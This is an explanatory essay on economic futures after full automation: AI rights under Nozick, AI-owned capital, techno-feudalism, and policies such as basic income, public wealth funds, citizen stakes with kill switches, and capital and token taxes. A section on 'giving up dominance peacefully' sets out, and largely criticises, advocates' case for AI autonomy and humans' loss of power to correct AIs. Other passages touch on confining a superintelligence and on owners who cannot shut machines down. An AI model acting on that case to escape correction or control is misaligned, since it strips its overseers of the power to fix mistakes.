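Nozick bases rights on capacities such as sentience, self-consciousness, reasoning, free will, acting on moral principles, and guiding one's life by an overall plan. He lists no biological requirement, so an AI with these capacities would seem to have the same rights as a person, including self-ownership. A company that owned it would then be keeping a slave.

This would make versions (b) and (c) unjust, since people there live on the profits of AIs they own. Nozick's comparison of taxes to unpaid labour would then apply to the owners, who would be taking all of the AIs' hours. Version (a) could still be just, since AIs there own themselves and what they produce. But if AIs have none of these capacities, version (a) has a problem, because something without rights can't own a factory. The productive base would then either have no rightful owner or still belong to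 the people who built it.

Perhaps developers could build AIs that don't mind being owned. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) think an AI could be as intelligent as a person yet have no interest in avoiding slavery or exploitation. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises a darker version of the idea, in which AI workers are much like slaves and selection favours those that like it.

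Advocates of AI autonomy compare designing AIs to want to serve people to genetically engineering a child to want nothing except to serve her parents. Most people would be horrified by that, even if the child were happy. Nozick thought a free society would let an adult sell himself into slavery, but that adult could have refused, whereas designers choose an AI's wishes before it exists. One difference between the child and an AI is that the child could otherwise have had an ordinary human life, and an AI may have no equivalent.

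### Suffering that nobody has to prevent

Tegmark objected that libertarian utopia would contain much preventable suffering, because nobody would have to help people who live in poverty, fear or depression.

His example is *Manna*, a 2003 novel by Marshall Brain, the founder of HowStuffWorks. In it, software called Manna first gives fast-food workers step-by-step instructions through headsets. Machines later take over the work, and most Americans become unemployable. They end up in cheap housing run by robots, which feed them and keep them out of rich people's sight. Contraceptives in the water stop them from having children.

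Nozick's libertarianism would forbid secretly drugging people, because that violates their rights regardless of what they own, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to offer the unemployed a better life. The happier half of the novel also depends on property. The narrator escapes to a community in Australia whose members all own equal shares, and he can go because his father bought him a share years earlier.

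Machine minds could suffer too. Tegmark imagined a vindictive person legally copying an enemy's uploaded mind and torturing the copy in a virtual world. This could be legal only if the copy counted as the torturer's property. If the copy had its own rights, Nozick's theory would forbid torturing it, just as it forbids torturing a human. Rules that protect property therefore also need to specify which minds can own property or be owned.

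Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons why people might overlook such suffering. A digital mind can run inside a processor, with no face or voice to show distress. Developers might create one by accident, since training can generate large numbers of agents. It may be unclear what hurts a mind very different from ours. Because copies could be cheap and run fast, one careless or cruel person could quickly cause enormous suffering.

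Preventing human poverty would be easier. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 percent of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year once the economy reached 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. That would take about six doublings, or six months at the pace Hanson imagined. They argue that in a world that rich, whether the rich give anything at all matters much more than whether they give 1 percent or 10 percent.

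The risk that an owner gives nothing away is a reason to prefer many owners with different values. If there is only one owner, who has a 50 percent chance of giving nothing, everyone else has the same chance of getting nothing. With ten such owners deciding independently, the chance that all of them give nothing is about 0.1 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues also think that fairness requires sharing the benefits. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI still bears part of the risk that it will destroy humanity, so she should get part of the gains if things go well. Nozick's theory offers some support, because it allows people to do certain things to others without their consent if they compensate them. But nobody can compensate a person for killing her. Taken strictly, this might mean that developers need everyone's permission before risking everyone's lives, though a rule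 that strict would also forbid driving, since drivers risk killing others.

### When someone else owns a galaxy

According to Zvi, Patel thinks it would be hard to justify a few people owning nearly everything, even if everyone were safe and comfortable. Patel would object to the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page owning galaxies even if ordinary people could have $10 million a year in real income. Trammell and Patel point out in their essay that income would have almost nothing to do with merit, and that people see inherited wealth as a less just source of inequality than work. They add that society would no longer need to reward hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn.

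Zvi would accept other people owning galaxies if the political system was stable and everyone could enjoy their money in peace. He asks what anyone would do with Andromeda. He would be delighted if he and his loved ones never aged or died and he had a thousand times his current wealth, whatever other people owned. He also doubts that every human mind should have a claim to roughly equal wealth if more capable AI minds have no such claim.

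Zvi cites a November 2025 *Nature* study in which Nicolas Sommet and four colleagues examined whether people are worse off in more unequal places, rather than whether poor people are worse off than rich ones. According to Conversable Economist's *economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well being* (2026), the researchers combined 168 earlier studies covering more than 11 million participants, mostly from nationally representative samples. They also repeated the analysis with surveys of more than two million people in over 150 countries.

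On average, people in more unequal places reported almost exactly the same life satisfaction and happiness as people elsewhere. Some studies found worse mental health there, but this link shrank to about zero after the researchers corrected for publication bias, the tendency for striking results from small studies to get published.

Earlier reviews were less reassuring. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health* describes one that found a 19 percent higher risk of depression in more unequal populations. Another review pooled nine studies and found a weak link between inequality and mental health problems in general. The *Nature* study is much larger, so it deserves more weight.

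It is good evidence that today's levels of inequality don't by themselves make people unhappy. But full automation could make incomes far more unequal than in any country on record, and most people in the surveys lived in societies that still needed their work. The results also varied somewhat, with inequality linked to lower well-being where inflation was high and to worse mental health where average incomes were low. Rising land and energy prices could put people in a similar position to those living with high inflation, even if machine-made goods kept getting cheaper.

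The study can't show whether vast fortunes are fair, or what their owners would do with them. Zvi accepts that the good argument against inequality is that wealth turns into power. Vast fortunes could also be wasted. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the stars humanity could reach might support about 10^35 human lives. If twenty people spent most of those resources on private whims, the loss could be enormous even if everyone on Earth was content.

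### Giving up dominance peacefully

Some advocates of AI autonomy would accept a future in which humans as a group have very little influence. They distinguish violent disempowerment, in which AIs kill people or take what they own, from peaceful disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and power shrinks but AIs leave them alone. Many British aristocrats lived well after their class lost its dominance, and ordinary people might also live well after humans lose theirs.

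Advocates argue that it shouldn't matter morally what a mind is made of. Parents expect their children to become independent and eventually run the world, and nobody considers this a catastrophe. If AIs have preferences as rich as a person's, it seems arbitrary to deny them the same freedom. Critics often reply that children will probably want worthwhile things, whereas AIs might want something pointless, such as endless paperclips. Advocates answer that any mind able to plan and act in a complicated world will probably have complicated wants, and perhaps feelings.

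This answer is the weakest part of the argument, because a machine could make very complicated plans for a simple goal, and nobody knows whether a machine that plans also has feelings. Bostrom and colleagues consider it quite unclear how sophisticated artificial agents can become before they are sentient. If AIs felt nothing, people would have peacefully handed most of the future to machines that couldn't enjoy it.

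Unlike children, AIs can also copy themselves quickly, and copies with votes would soon outnumber people. Bostrom and colleagues see three options: deny some minds an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. This makes it harder to treat all minds equally, even for someone who accepts the moral argument for doing so.

The most serious objection is that people would lose the power to correct mistakes. Goldstein and Salib explain the value of this power in their defence of democracy. When voters notice that things are going badly, they can remove the people in charge without bloodshed, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in the far future, because the range of possible outcomes will be wider and bad policies could last longer.

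People who owned a tiny share of the economy and could not outvote or outfight the AIs would have no such remedy. If the AIs' values changed, or the handover turned out to be a mistake, these owners could only ask for help. The British aristocrats took a smaller risk, because the people who replaced them were also human and needed the same air, water and food.

Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful that people would keep some power. They argue that a government funded by taxes on privately owned AIs would still depend on its citizens, since the owners could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production. But the threat of a shutdown works only if the owners can turn off the machines, and in version (b) they might not be able to. Goldstein and Salib also want to bring AIs into democratic institutions. Those institutions could still correct errors, but if most voters were AIs, AIs would decide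 what counted as an error.

Advocates of AI autonomy agree that people know far more about how children turn out than about how AIs will, and they favour giving AIs freedoms gradually. That would allow time to learn whether AIs deserve more trust, but people would have to find out while they could still take the freedoms back.

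## How it compares with other futures without work

Libertarian utopia is one of several futures in which people don't need to work. These futures can differ in who owns the productive base, who decides what it does, how people without capital live, and what keeps the arrangement in place. In Tegmark's libertarian utopia, AIs own and run the productive base, nothing guarantees a living to people without property, and the arrangement lasts as long as the AIs want property rules.

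### Tegmark's other futures

Egalitarian utopia is the closest thing in *Life 3.0* to an opposite of libertarian utopia. In Conn's summary, humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace because they have abolished property and everyone has a guaranteed income. Robots can build anything people want, and according to Shortform's *How AI Could Make a Post-Scarcity Society Possible*, their surplus lets the government pay everyone enough to buy whatever they need. People may still work for extra money, but productive jobs are hard to find because everyone already gets so much for free.

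An income seems odd in a society without property, since people use money to buy things that belong to someone else. The scheme makes most sense if nobody privately owns the robots, the land or the designs, and the income limits how much of the common output each person can use. Somebody still has to decide what the robots build, which leaves the government with a great deal of power.

Egalitarian utopia has no superintelligence. According to SuperSummary, it was the most popular scenario in a poll Tegmark conducted, but it is inherently unstable because people may build a superintelligence anyway. It can therefore fail as soon as powerful AIs exist, whereas libertarian utopia fails if those AIs stop respecting weak owners.

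In the benevolent dictator scenario, a single superintelligence openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. Tegmark imagines it dividing the Earth into sectors with different ways of life and letting people choose among them. People without capital would live very well, because the AI provides for everyone. Legal title would matter little, since the AI could change any rule.

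The dictator scenario solves some of libertarian utopia's problems. Nobody has to worry that a coalition of AIs will seize human property, or that the landless will starve. But this depends on one AI having good values and keeping them, and people could not remove it if they had misjudged those values. By contrast, Hanson's retirees and Assadi's human owners were supposed to be safe even among AIs that didn't care about them.

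Humans keep control in the enslaved god scenario, where they confine a superintelligence and use it to produce extraordinary technology and wealth. Whether this is good for everyone else depends on who is in charge. An elected government might use the machine to create something like egalitarian utopia, while a company's founders might use it to make themselves rulers. The arrangement lasts only while the confinement holds and the controllers' successors keep to the original purpose. Tegmark doubts that humans are good at keeping to a purpose across generations. He gives the example of the Catholic Church, which has survived for two thousand years and which people have criticised both for changing its goals too much and for changing them too little.

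### Rule by a few owners

Techno-feudalism is a common name for a future in which the few people who own the AI also rule. It goes further than version (c) of libertarian utopia, where a few people own nearly everything but a government might still tax them.

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, tries to measure the change with a "power shift" index:

S = (income of AI workers + income from AI-owned capital) / total income

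The index, S, runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't show which humans benefit, so it doesn't measure techno-feudalism. If people owned the AIs and collected their income, S would be the same whether one person owned them all or every citizen had an equal stake. S also stays constant in the paper's simplest model, where the formula fixes each input's share of income. If AI starts with half of all income in that model, it still has half after the number of AIs grows a millionfold. Power shifts only if AI also becomes a better substitute for people or more important to production.

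*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) gives a more convincing account of how owners could come to rule. People will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use it to find security flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to detect fraud, and cities may need it to stop killer drones. Eventually every army would depend on it too, which would give the companies that supply it enormous influence.

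The leading companies are within a few months of one another, so a government or customer can still switch between them. Cotra thinks the situation would be especially precarious if AI began to improve itself rapidly. A lead of a few months might then be enough for one company to leave the others far behind.

The comparison with feudalism is in one way too mild. A medieval lord needed peasants to farm his land and men to fight for him, so he had some reason to keep them alive. The owners of a fully automated economy, with an automated army, would not need other people. Everyone else would live on whatever the owners gave them, and the arrangement would last as long as the owners kept control of the machines.

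### Five ways to share the machines

Most proposals for avoiding this outcome keep a market economy and share out its income or its capital. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho 2026), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, arranges the main proposals by how much control over capital they would give ordinary people. Jacobs and Imas (2026), economists at Google DeepMind, make a similar distinction in *Economic Policy for AGI*, where they judge eleven policies on people's agency and democratic power separately from their welfare. They also consider whether each policy is feasible and would hold up in different scenarios.

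Suppose a country of 100 million people has machines worth $100 trillion, which earn 10 percent, or $10 trillion, a year. Payments of $30,000 a year to everyone would take $3 trillion of that income, and any of the methods below could provide them. The methods differ in who owns the machines afterwards and in how easily somebody could stop the payments.

Under **philanthropy**, the owners keep their machines and choose to give away $3 trillion a year. Trammell and Ho imagine rich owners who cooperate only on condition that each gives. A single shock or renegotiation among the rich could end the payments, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this. The "Windfall Clause" is a firmer version, in which AI companies promise to share part of their profits if they ever capture a huge share of the economy. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* objects that the clause,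 like a basic income, relies entirely on redistributing wealth after a few people have it. A company with profits that large might also be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

Under a **tax-funded basic income**, the government taxes the machines' income at 30 percent and pays out the revenue in cash. The owners keep title and run their companies, within whatever laws the voters can still influence. In a related scheme, universal basic services, the government provides things like food and housing directly.

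A legislature could end a basic income by passing a new budget, or let it shrink relative to the economy by leaving the payment unchanged. If the economy doubled every ten years, a payment fixed at $30,000 would fall from 30 percent of the income from the machines to less than 1 percent after 50 years. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to tie the payment to total capital income, but they expect capital owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly.

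Trammell and Ho warn against being too fatalistic about this. Rich countries already make large payments to old, disabled and very poor people whose work has little market value. When a rich person cheats on his taxes, other rich people's taxes help pay for the courts that make him comply, and they accept this because the same courts would pursue them if they cheated. This is a fair reply to the claim that transfers to unproductive people must collapse, though these countries all still depend on other people's work.

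With a **public wealth fund**, the government acquires 30 percent of the shares and pays out the dividends. Because the state owns the shares, it can vote at shareholder meetings as well as make laws, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Some funds, such as Norway's, pay for public services instead of sending people money.

Alaska's fund, which invests oil revenue and pays every resident a yearly dividend, shows how a government could undo this. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend during a budget crisis. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the payment depended on the annual budget, so residents had no right to the fund's income. A fund also concentrates control in the state. If the government stopped serving its citizens, its 30 percent stake in every company would make it harder to resist.

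**Individual stakes.** Under universal basic capital, each person gets shares worth $300,000, which pay the same $30,000. Citizens own the shares directly, so they can vote them and collect dividends without going through the state. Growiec and colleagues describe one plan in which large firms hand over part of their market value to a fund that issues equal "supershares" to everyone. To undo this, a government would have to take property from 100 million people.

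People could undo shared ownership by selling their stakes. In 1992 the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply for cash, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry, partly through later deals with the government. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people should not be able to transfer their stakes or accumulate other people's. But owners who can't sell their shares lose the easiest way to escape bad managers.

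Growiec and colleagues also say that individual stakes keep pace with the economy automatically. This is true only if each stake is a fixed fraction of all capital, including new companies. Suppose instead that citizens get 30 percent of today's machines and spend everything those machines earn, while other owners reinvest half their income. After 50 years, the other owners' machines would be worth about $800 trillion and the citizens' would still be worth $30 trillion, so the citizens' share would have fallen from 30 percent to less than 4 percent. A public wealth fund that paid out all its returns would have the same problem.

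**Stakes with kill switches.** In the last future on the list, every citizen owns particular machines and has a device that can direct, shut down or destroy them. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be immensely dangerous, but it shows what tangible control would mean. Even after machines had taken over the work, citizens could stop production, as workers can today by going on strike.

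Of the five methods, only this one gives people control without depending on a government or a court. Somebody could still undo it by disabling the switches or persuading people not to use them. Companies would also have good reason to move important work to machines that nobody else could turn off. People who shut down their machines would lose income, as strikers lose their wages, so they would need enough savings to live on until the shutdown ended.

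The other methods restore less control than they may seem to. An individual stake comes with a vote, but a person with one hundred-millionth of the votes may be an owner in name only, like the humans of version (b). Trammell and Ho point out that a democratically run fund could sometimes give citizens more control than individual stakes would, because it can study a company and cast all its votes together. They also suggest new kinds of shares, such as ones that let a minority veto certain changes in company policy.

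People could use a basic income to buy shares, so the state needs a reason to give them capital instead of cash. One reason is that people used to living on wages might save too little. Another is that a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers and can buy into private companies. The best reason is that concentrated control of the machines endangers everyone. A person who spends all her money instead of buying shares weakens her neighbours' protection as well as her own, and she has little reason to consider theirs.

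### Rights to unclaimed space

Miller and co-authors have proposed giving people another kind of individual stake, tradeable rights to resources in space that nobody owns yet. Its political advantage over the other methods is that it takes nothing from existing owners. Someone with no savings could sell part of her claim now, and whatever she kept might make her heirs very rich.

The claim's price would depend on whether buyers expected anyone to honour it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, so governments would probably need a new agreement before they could grant rights there. A company or an AI that reached an asteroid first could also ignore a claim held by someone on Earth. The rights could provide income quite soon if people trusted them, but they would give control only to holders who could reach the territory or had a powerful authority to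 enforce their rights. Since the rights could be traded, a few people might also end up owning most of them, as happened with the Russian vouchers.

### A worldwide tax on capital

Trammell and Patel think that a global and highly progressive tax on capital or capital income would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality under full automation, unless the rich become unusually generous. The tax has to be progressive because it is meant to stop large fortunes from growing faster than small ones.

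The two savers in their argument both earn 10 percent a year. She reinvests 80 percent of her income and he reinvests half of his, so her fortune grows by 8 percent a year and his by 5. A tax of 37.5 percent on her income, with none on his, would leave her with a return of 6.25 percent. If she still reinvested 80 percent of that, her fortune would grow by 5 percent, the same as his. The tax would have to continue indefinitely, because the gap would start to grow again once it ended.

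A tax on capital has to be global because capital can move. If one country stayed outside the agreement, an owner could move her machines there and pull ahead of others again. That country would have a strong reason to stay out, since attracting capital would be the main way to become richer once production no longer needed workers. A tax on land avoids this problem because nobody can move land.

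Albrecht objects that under the tax, investors would build fewer machines and wages would fall. This objection matters less after full automation, but fewer machines would still leave less revenue to share. As Zvi noted, the tax would also need a government strong enough to collect it, and such a government's power over every fortune in the world would also be dangerous.

Even a successful capital tax mainly restores lost income. The owners still own and control the machines, and they always have a reason to use that control against the tax. The tax would change who owned the machines only if the government took payment in shares or used the revenue to buy shares.

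Growiec and colleagues report that consumption taxes discourage investment less than capital taxes do, and could raise much of the revenue while human work was losing its value. But Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe a later stage in which AI systems use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy, and governments would have to tax capital directly.

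### Should governments tax the chips or the software?

Growiec and colleagues' September 2026 survey compares these policies in their model, where nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital. In the long run, a policy reduces inequality only if it shares out that income:

- Individual stakes work, and they are the only policy in the survey that makes ownership itself more equal.
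- A basic income works if taxes on capital, computing power or robots pay for it.
- Taxes on land, energy or consumption have weaker or less certain effects.
- Taxes on AI software lose their effect, because software's share of income shrinks towards zero.

The survey also covers a plan in which governments limit the total number of robots and the amount of computing power, sell permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. The plan resembles a capital tax but is harder to evade because companies must pay before they build anything.

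The result weakens the case for token taxes, which charge for AI use by the token, a small chunk of text that models process. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue that surcharges on AI use at the point of sale could protect government revenue. Critics have a more practical objection to a fixed charge per token. According to figures in another 2026 paper, the price of a token has been falling about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a charge that began at 10 percent of the price would be 20 times the price a year later. Companies also decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the number they report. A tax set as a percentage of the sale price would avoid both problems, but its revenue would still shrink if competition made software nearly free.

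*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about what to tax. In its model, anyone can buy robots and chips, so competition drives down the profits from them. The maker of a leading AI system can keep charging far more than the system costs to run, so the lasting profit comes from software. The disagreement is mainly about how much competition AI companies will face. If many companies offer equally good AI, hardware will probably earn most of the income. If one or two stay ahead, they can keep much of it. A government that doesn't know which will happen has a reason to tax both hardware and software.

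### A country that rents its AI

Wossnig's simulation from June 2026 follows 2,000 households over 600 periods, along with a firm, a government and the rest of the world. Robots gradually take over routine work, and AI takes over office work somewhat later and faster. Households save different amounts and earn different returns, as real ones do. The accounts have to balance, so every payment by one party is income for another.

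The main version describes a country like Britain that uses AI from an American or Chinese company. The company charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value added in the part of the economy that uses AI, or about 13 percent of the country's total output. Local firms deduct the fee as a cost, so ordinary corporate tax does not capture it. The foreign company then spends its profits on shares in the country's businesses. Without a tax on the fee, foreigners' share of the country's capital climbs towards 80 percent during the transition and later settles near 70 percent.

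| Policy | Tax revenue, as a share of output | Share of capital that foreigners own at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on the fee | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on fees leaving the country, paid out to citizens | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together, with computers kept at home | 5.2% | 48% |

In the simulation, ownership moves abroad without theft or broken contracts, because the foreign company receives a steady licence fee and keeps reinvesting it. In a separate experiment without the fee, foreigners started with 60 percent of the capital and local savers gradually bought nearly all of it back.

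The same thing could happen with AIs in place of foreigners. Growiec and colleagues point out that, for the people of a country, it makes no difference whether foreign owners or independent AIs receive the income. Wossnig's simulation can therefore also model dilution. It suggests that a tax on what AIs earn from humans could slow the fall in the human share, as long as humans could still collect the tax.

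The figures depend heavily on some assumptions. In the main version, the foreign company can spend its profits only on the country's own assets. If it took all of them home as goods instead, it would end up owning none of the capital, but lower investment would reduce the country's output by roughly a quarter to a third. Nobody has measured the licence fee, and leading AI companies were still losing money when Wossnig wrote. If the fee grew as AI became more essential, foreign ownership could reach 82 to 99 percent.

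A levy also has drawbacks. When Wossnig lets the company respond by offering less AI, output falls to about 78 percent of its untaxed level, though the levy still raises money. The company can't avoid the tax by moving its computers, because it applies to sales in the country, but it can avoid part of it by booking the fees in a tax haven. Competition from cheap rival models would solve the ownership problem without a tax by shrinking the fee, but it would leave the government with nothing to collect.

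If the AI company is domestic, as in the United States, the profit stays in the country and makes the company's owners richer, and the government can tax that wealth. In an earlier set of experiments, a wealth tax of 2 percent cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax that paid for a basic income cut it only to 0.58. The wealth tax had such a large effect because people paid part of it in shares, which changed who owned the capital. Real governments would find this harder, since the simulated state receives shares at full value and never has to sell them in a falling market.

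### Proposals and laws by late 2026

Public ownership has become popular in the United States. Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, writes that the idea of a public stake in companies profiting from automation went from the fringe to apparent consensus in about ten months. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock. A national fund would hold the shares and pay everyone dividends. President Trump signed an executive order for a sovereign wealth fund, and his administration has taken stakes in companies including the chipmaker Intel, the mining company MP Materials and US Steel.

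The administration's stakes give the government some ownership but don't give citizens an income or a vote. Sanders's bill would provide income, and the amount of control would depend on the kind of stock. For example, even a shareholder with a very large holding of Anthropic's Class A shares could not outvote the founders' single Class F share.

OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund in April. It would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. In the passage Futurism quotes, OpenAI leaves the hardest part, how to finance the fund, to policymakers and AI companies. Futurism objects that the fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Spreading the investments widely would reduce this risk, and a basic income funded by taxing the same companies would have a similar problem.

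Elon Musk has promised a "universal high income", to be funded by enormous gains in productivity. Higher productivity can make such payments affordable, but it doesn't oblige anyone to make them. Weeks argues that taxation already gives governments a good way to share AI's wealth, and distrusts schemes that run through infrastructure the two men control.

Most of the tax proposals in Wossnig's account are modest. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, and the Michigan Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow wanted a token tax to finance a workers' fund. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed adding 10 percent to what customers pay for tokens. Dario Amodei of Anthropic floated a levy of about 3 percent on revenue from AI models. Senator Elizabeth Warren favoured a tax on the energy that data centres use. All of these would raise money for the government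 or for displaced workers without changing who owns AI companies.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026), another paper from September, combines a tax with public ownership. Companies would pay more if they replaced workers and less if they retrained them. In one example, a delivery firm adds $1 million of value in a month, and an official ledger credits 55 percent of it, or $550,000, to AI and robots. After deducting $50,000 of costs, the firm pays 12.6 percent of the remaining $500,000, which is $63,000. Of this, $25,200 funds lower payroll taxes and $37,800 goes into a public wealth fund. Firms that receive major public support would also give the fund 1 to 5 percent of their equity.

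The equity would give the public a small but lasting stake. The tax is less plausible, because somebody would have to calculate how much of each delivery was due to a person, a robot or software, and firms would have good reason to dispute the answer. Syed and colleagues say their simulations support the plan, but they describe the results only in general terms, without figures.

Governments have enacted much less than they have discussed. According to Growiec and colleagues, no country has permanently adopted a universal basic income. The closest existing tax to Wossnig's levy is a tax on digital revenue, which Britain has charged at 2 percent since 2020. The United States regards such taxes as discrimination against its companies and has threatened tariffs. Canada repealed its tax and India dropped a similar levy. A small tax on foreign technology companies has therefore proved hard to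 keep, even while those companies own far less of the economy than they do in the simulation.

The table compares the outcomes. A basic income restores people's income without giving them control over production, while a public wealth fund adds some control through the state. Individual ownership stakes give people legal title and a vote, but they would need something like a kill switch to be sure they could stop the machines.

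| Outcome | Who owns the productive base? | Who decides what it does? | How do people without capital live? | What keeps it in place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | AIs | AIs | They have no assured income | The AIs' own interest in secure property |
| Egalitarian utopia | No private owner | A human government | A guaranteed income | Nobody builds a superintelligence |
| Benevolent dictator | Title hardly matters | One superintelligence | The AI provides for them | The AI's values and its power |
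| Enslaved god | The humans who confine the AI | Those humans | Whatever the controllers allow | The confinement, and the controllers' goals |
| Techno-feudalism | A few people | Those few | Gifts from the owners | Machines that obey the owners |
| Tax-funded basic income | Private owners, mostly rich | Those owners, within the law | Cash from taxes | A government willing and able to tax |
| Public wealth fund | The state owns part | Private owners, and the state through its votes | Dividends or public services | The fund's rules, and a government that follows them |
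| Individual stakes | Every citizen owns part | Shareholders in law, perhaps AI managers in practice | Dividends on the stake everyone receives | Courts, and limits on selling |
| Individual stakes with kill switches | Every citizen owns part | Managers, but citizens can stop their own machines | Dividends on the stake everyone receives | Switches that still work, and people willing to use them |
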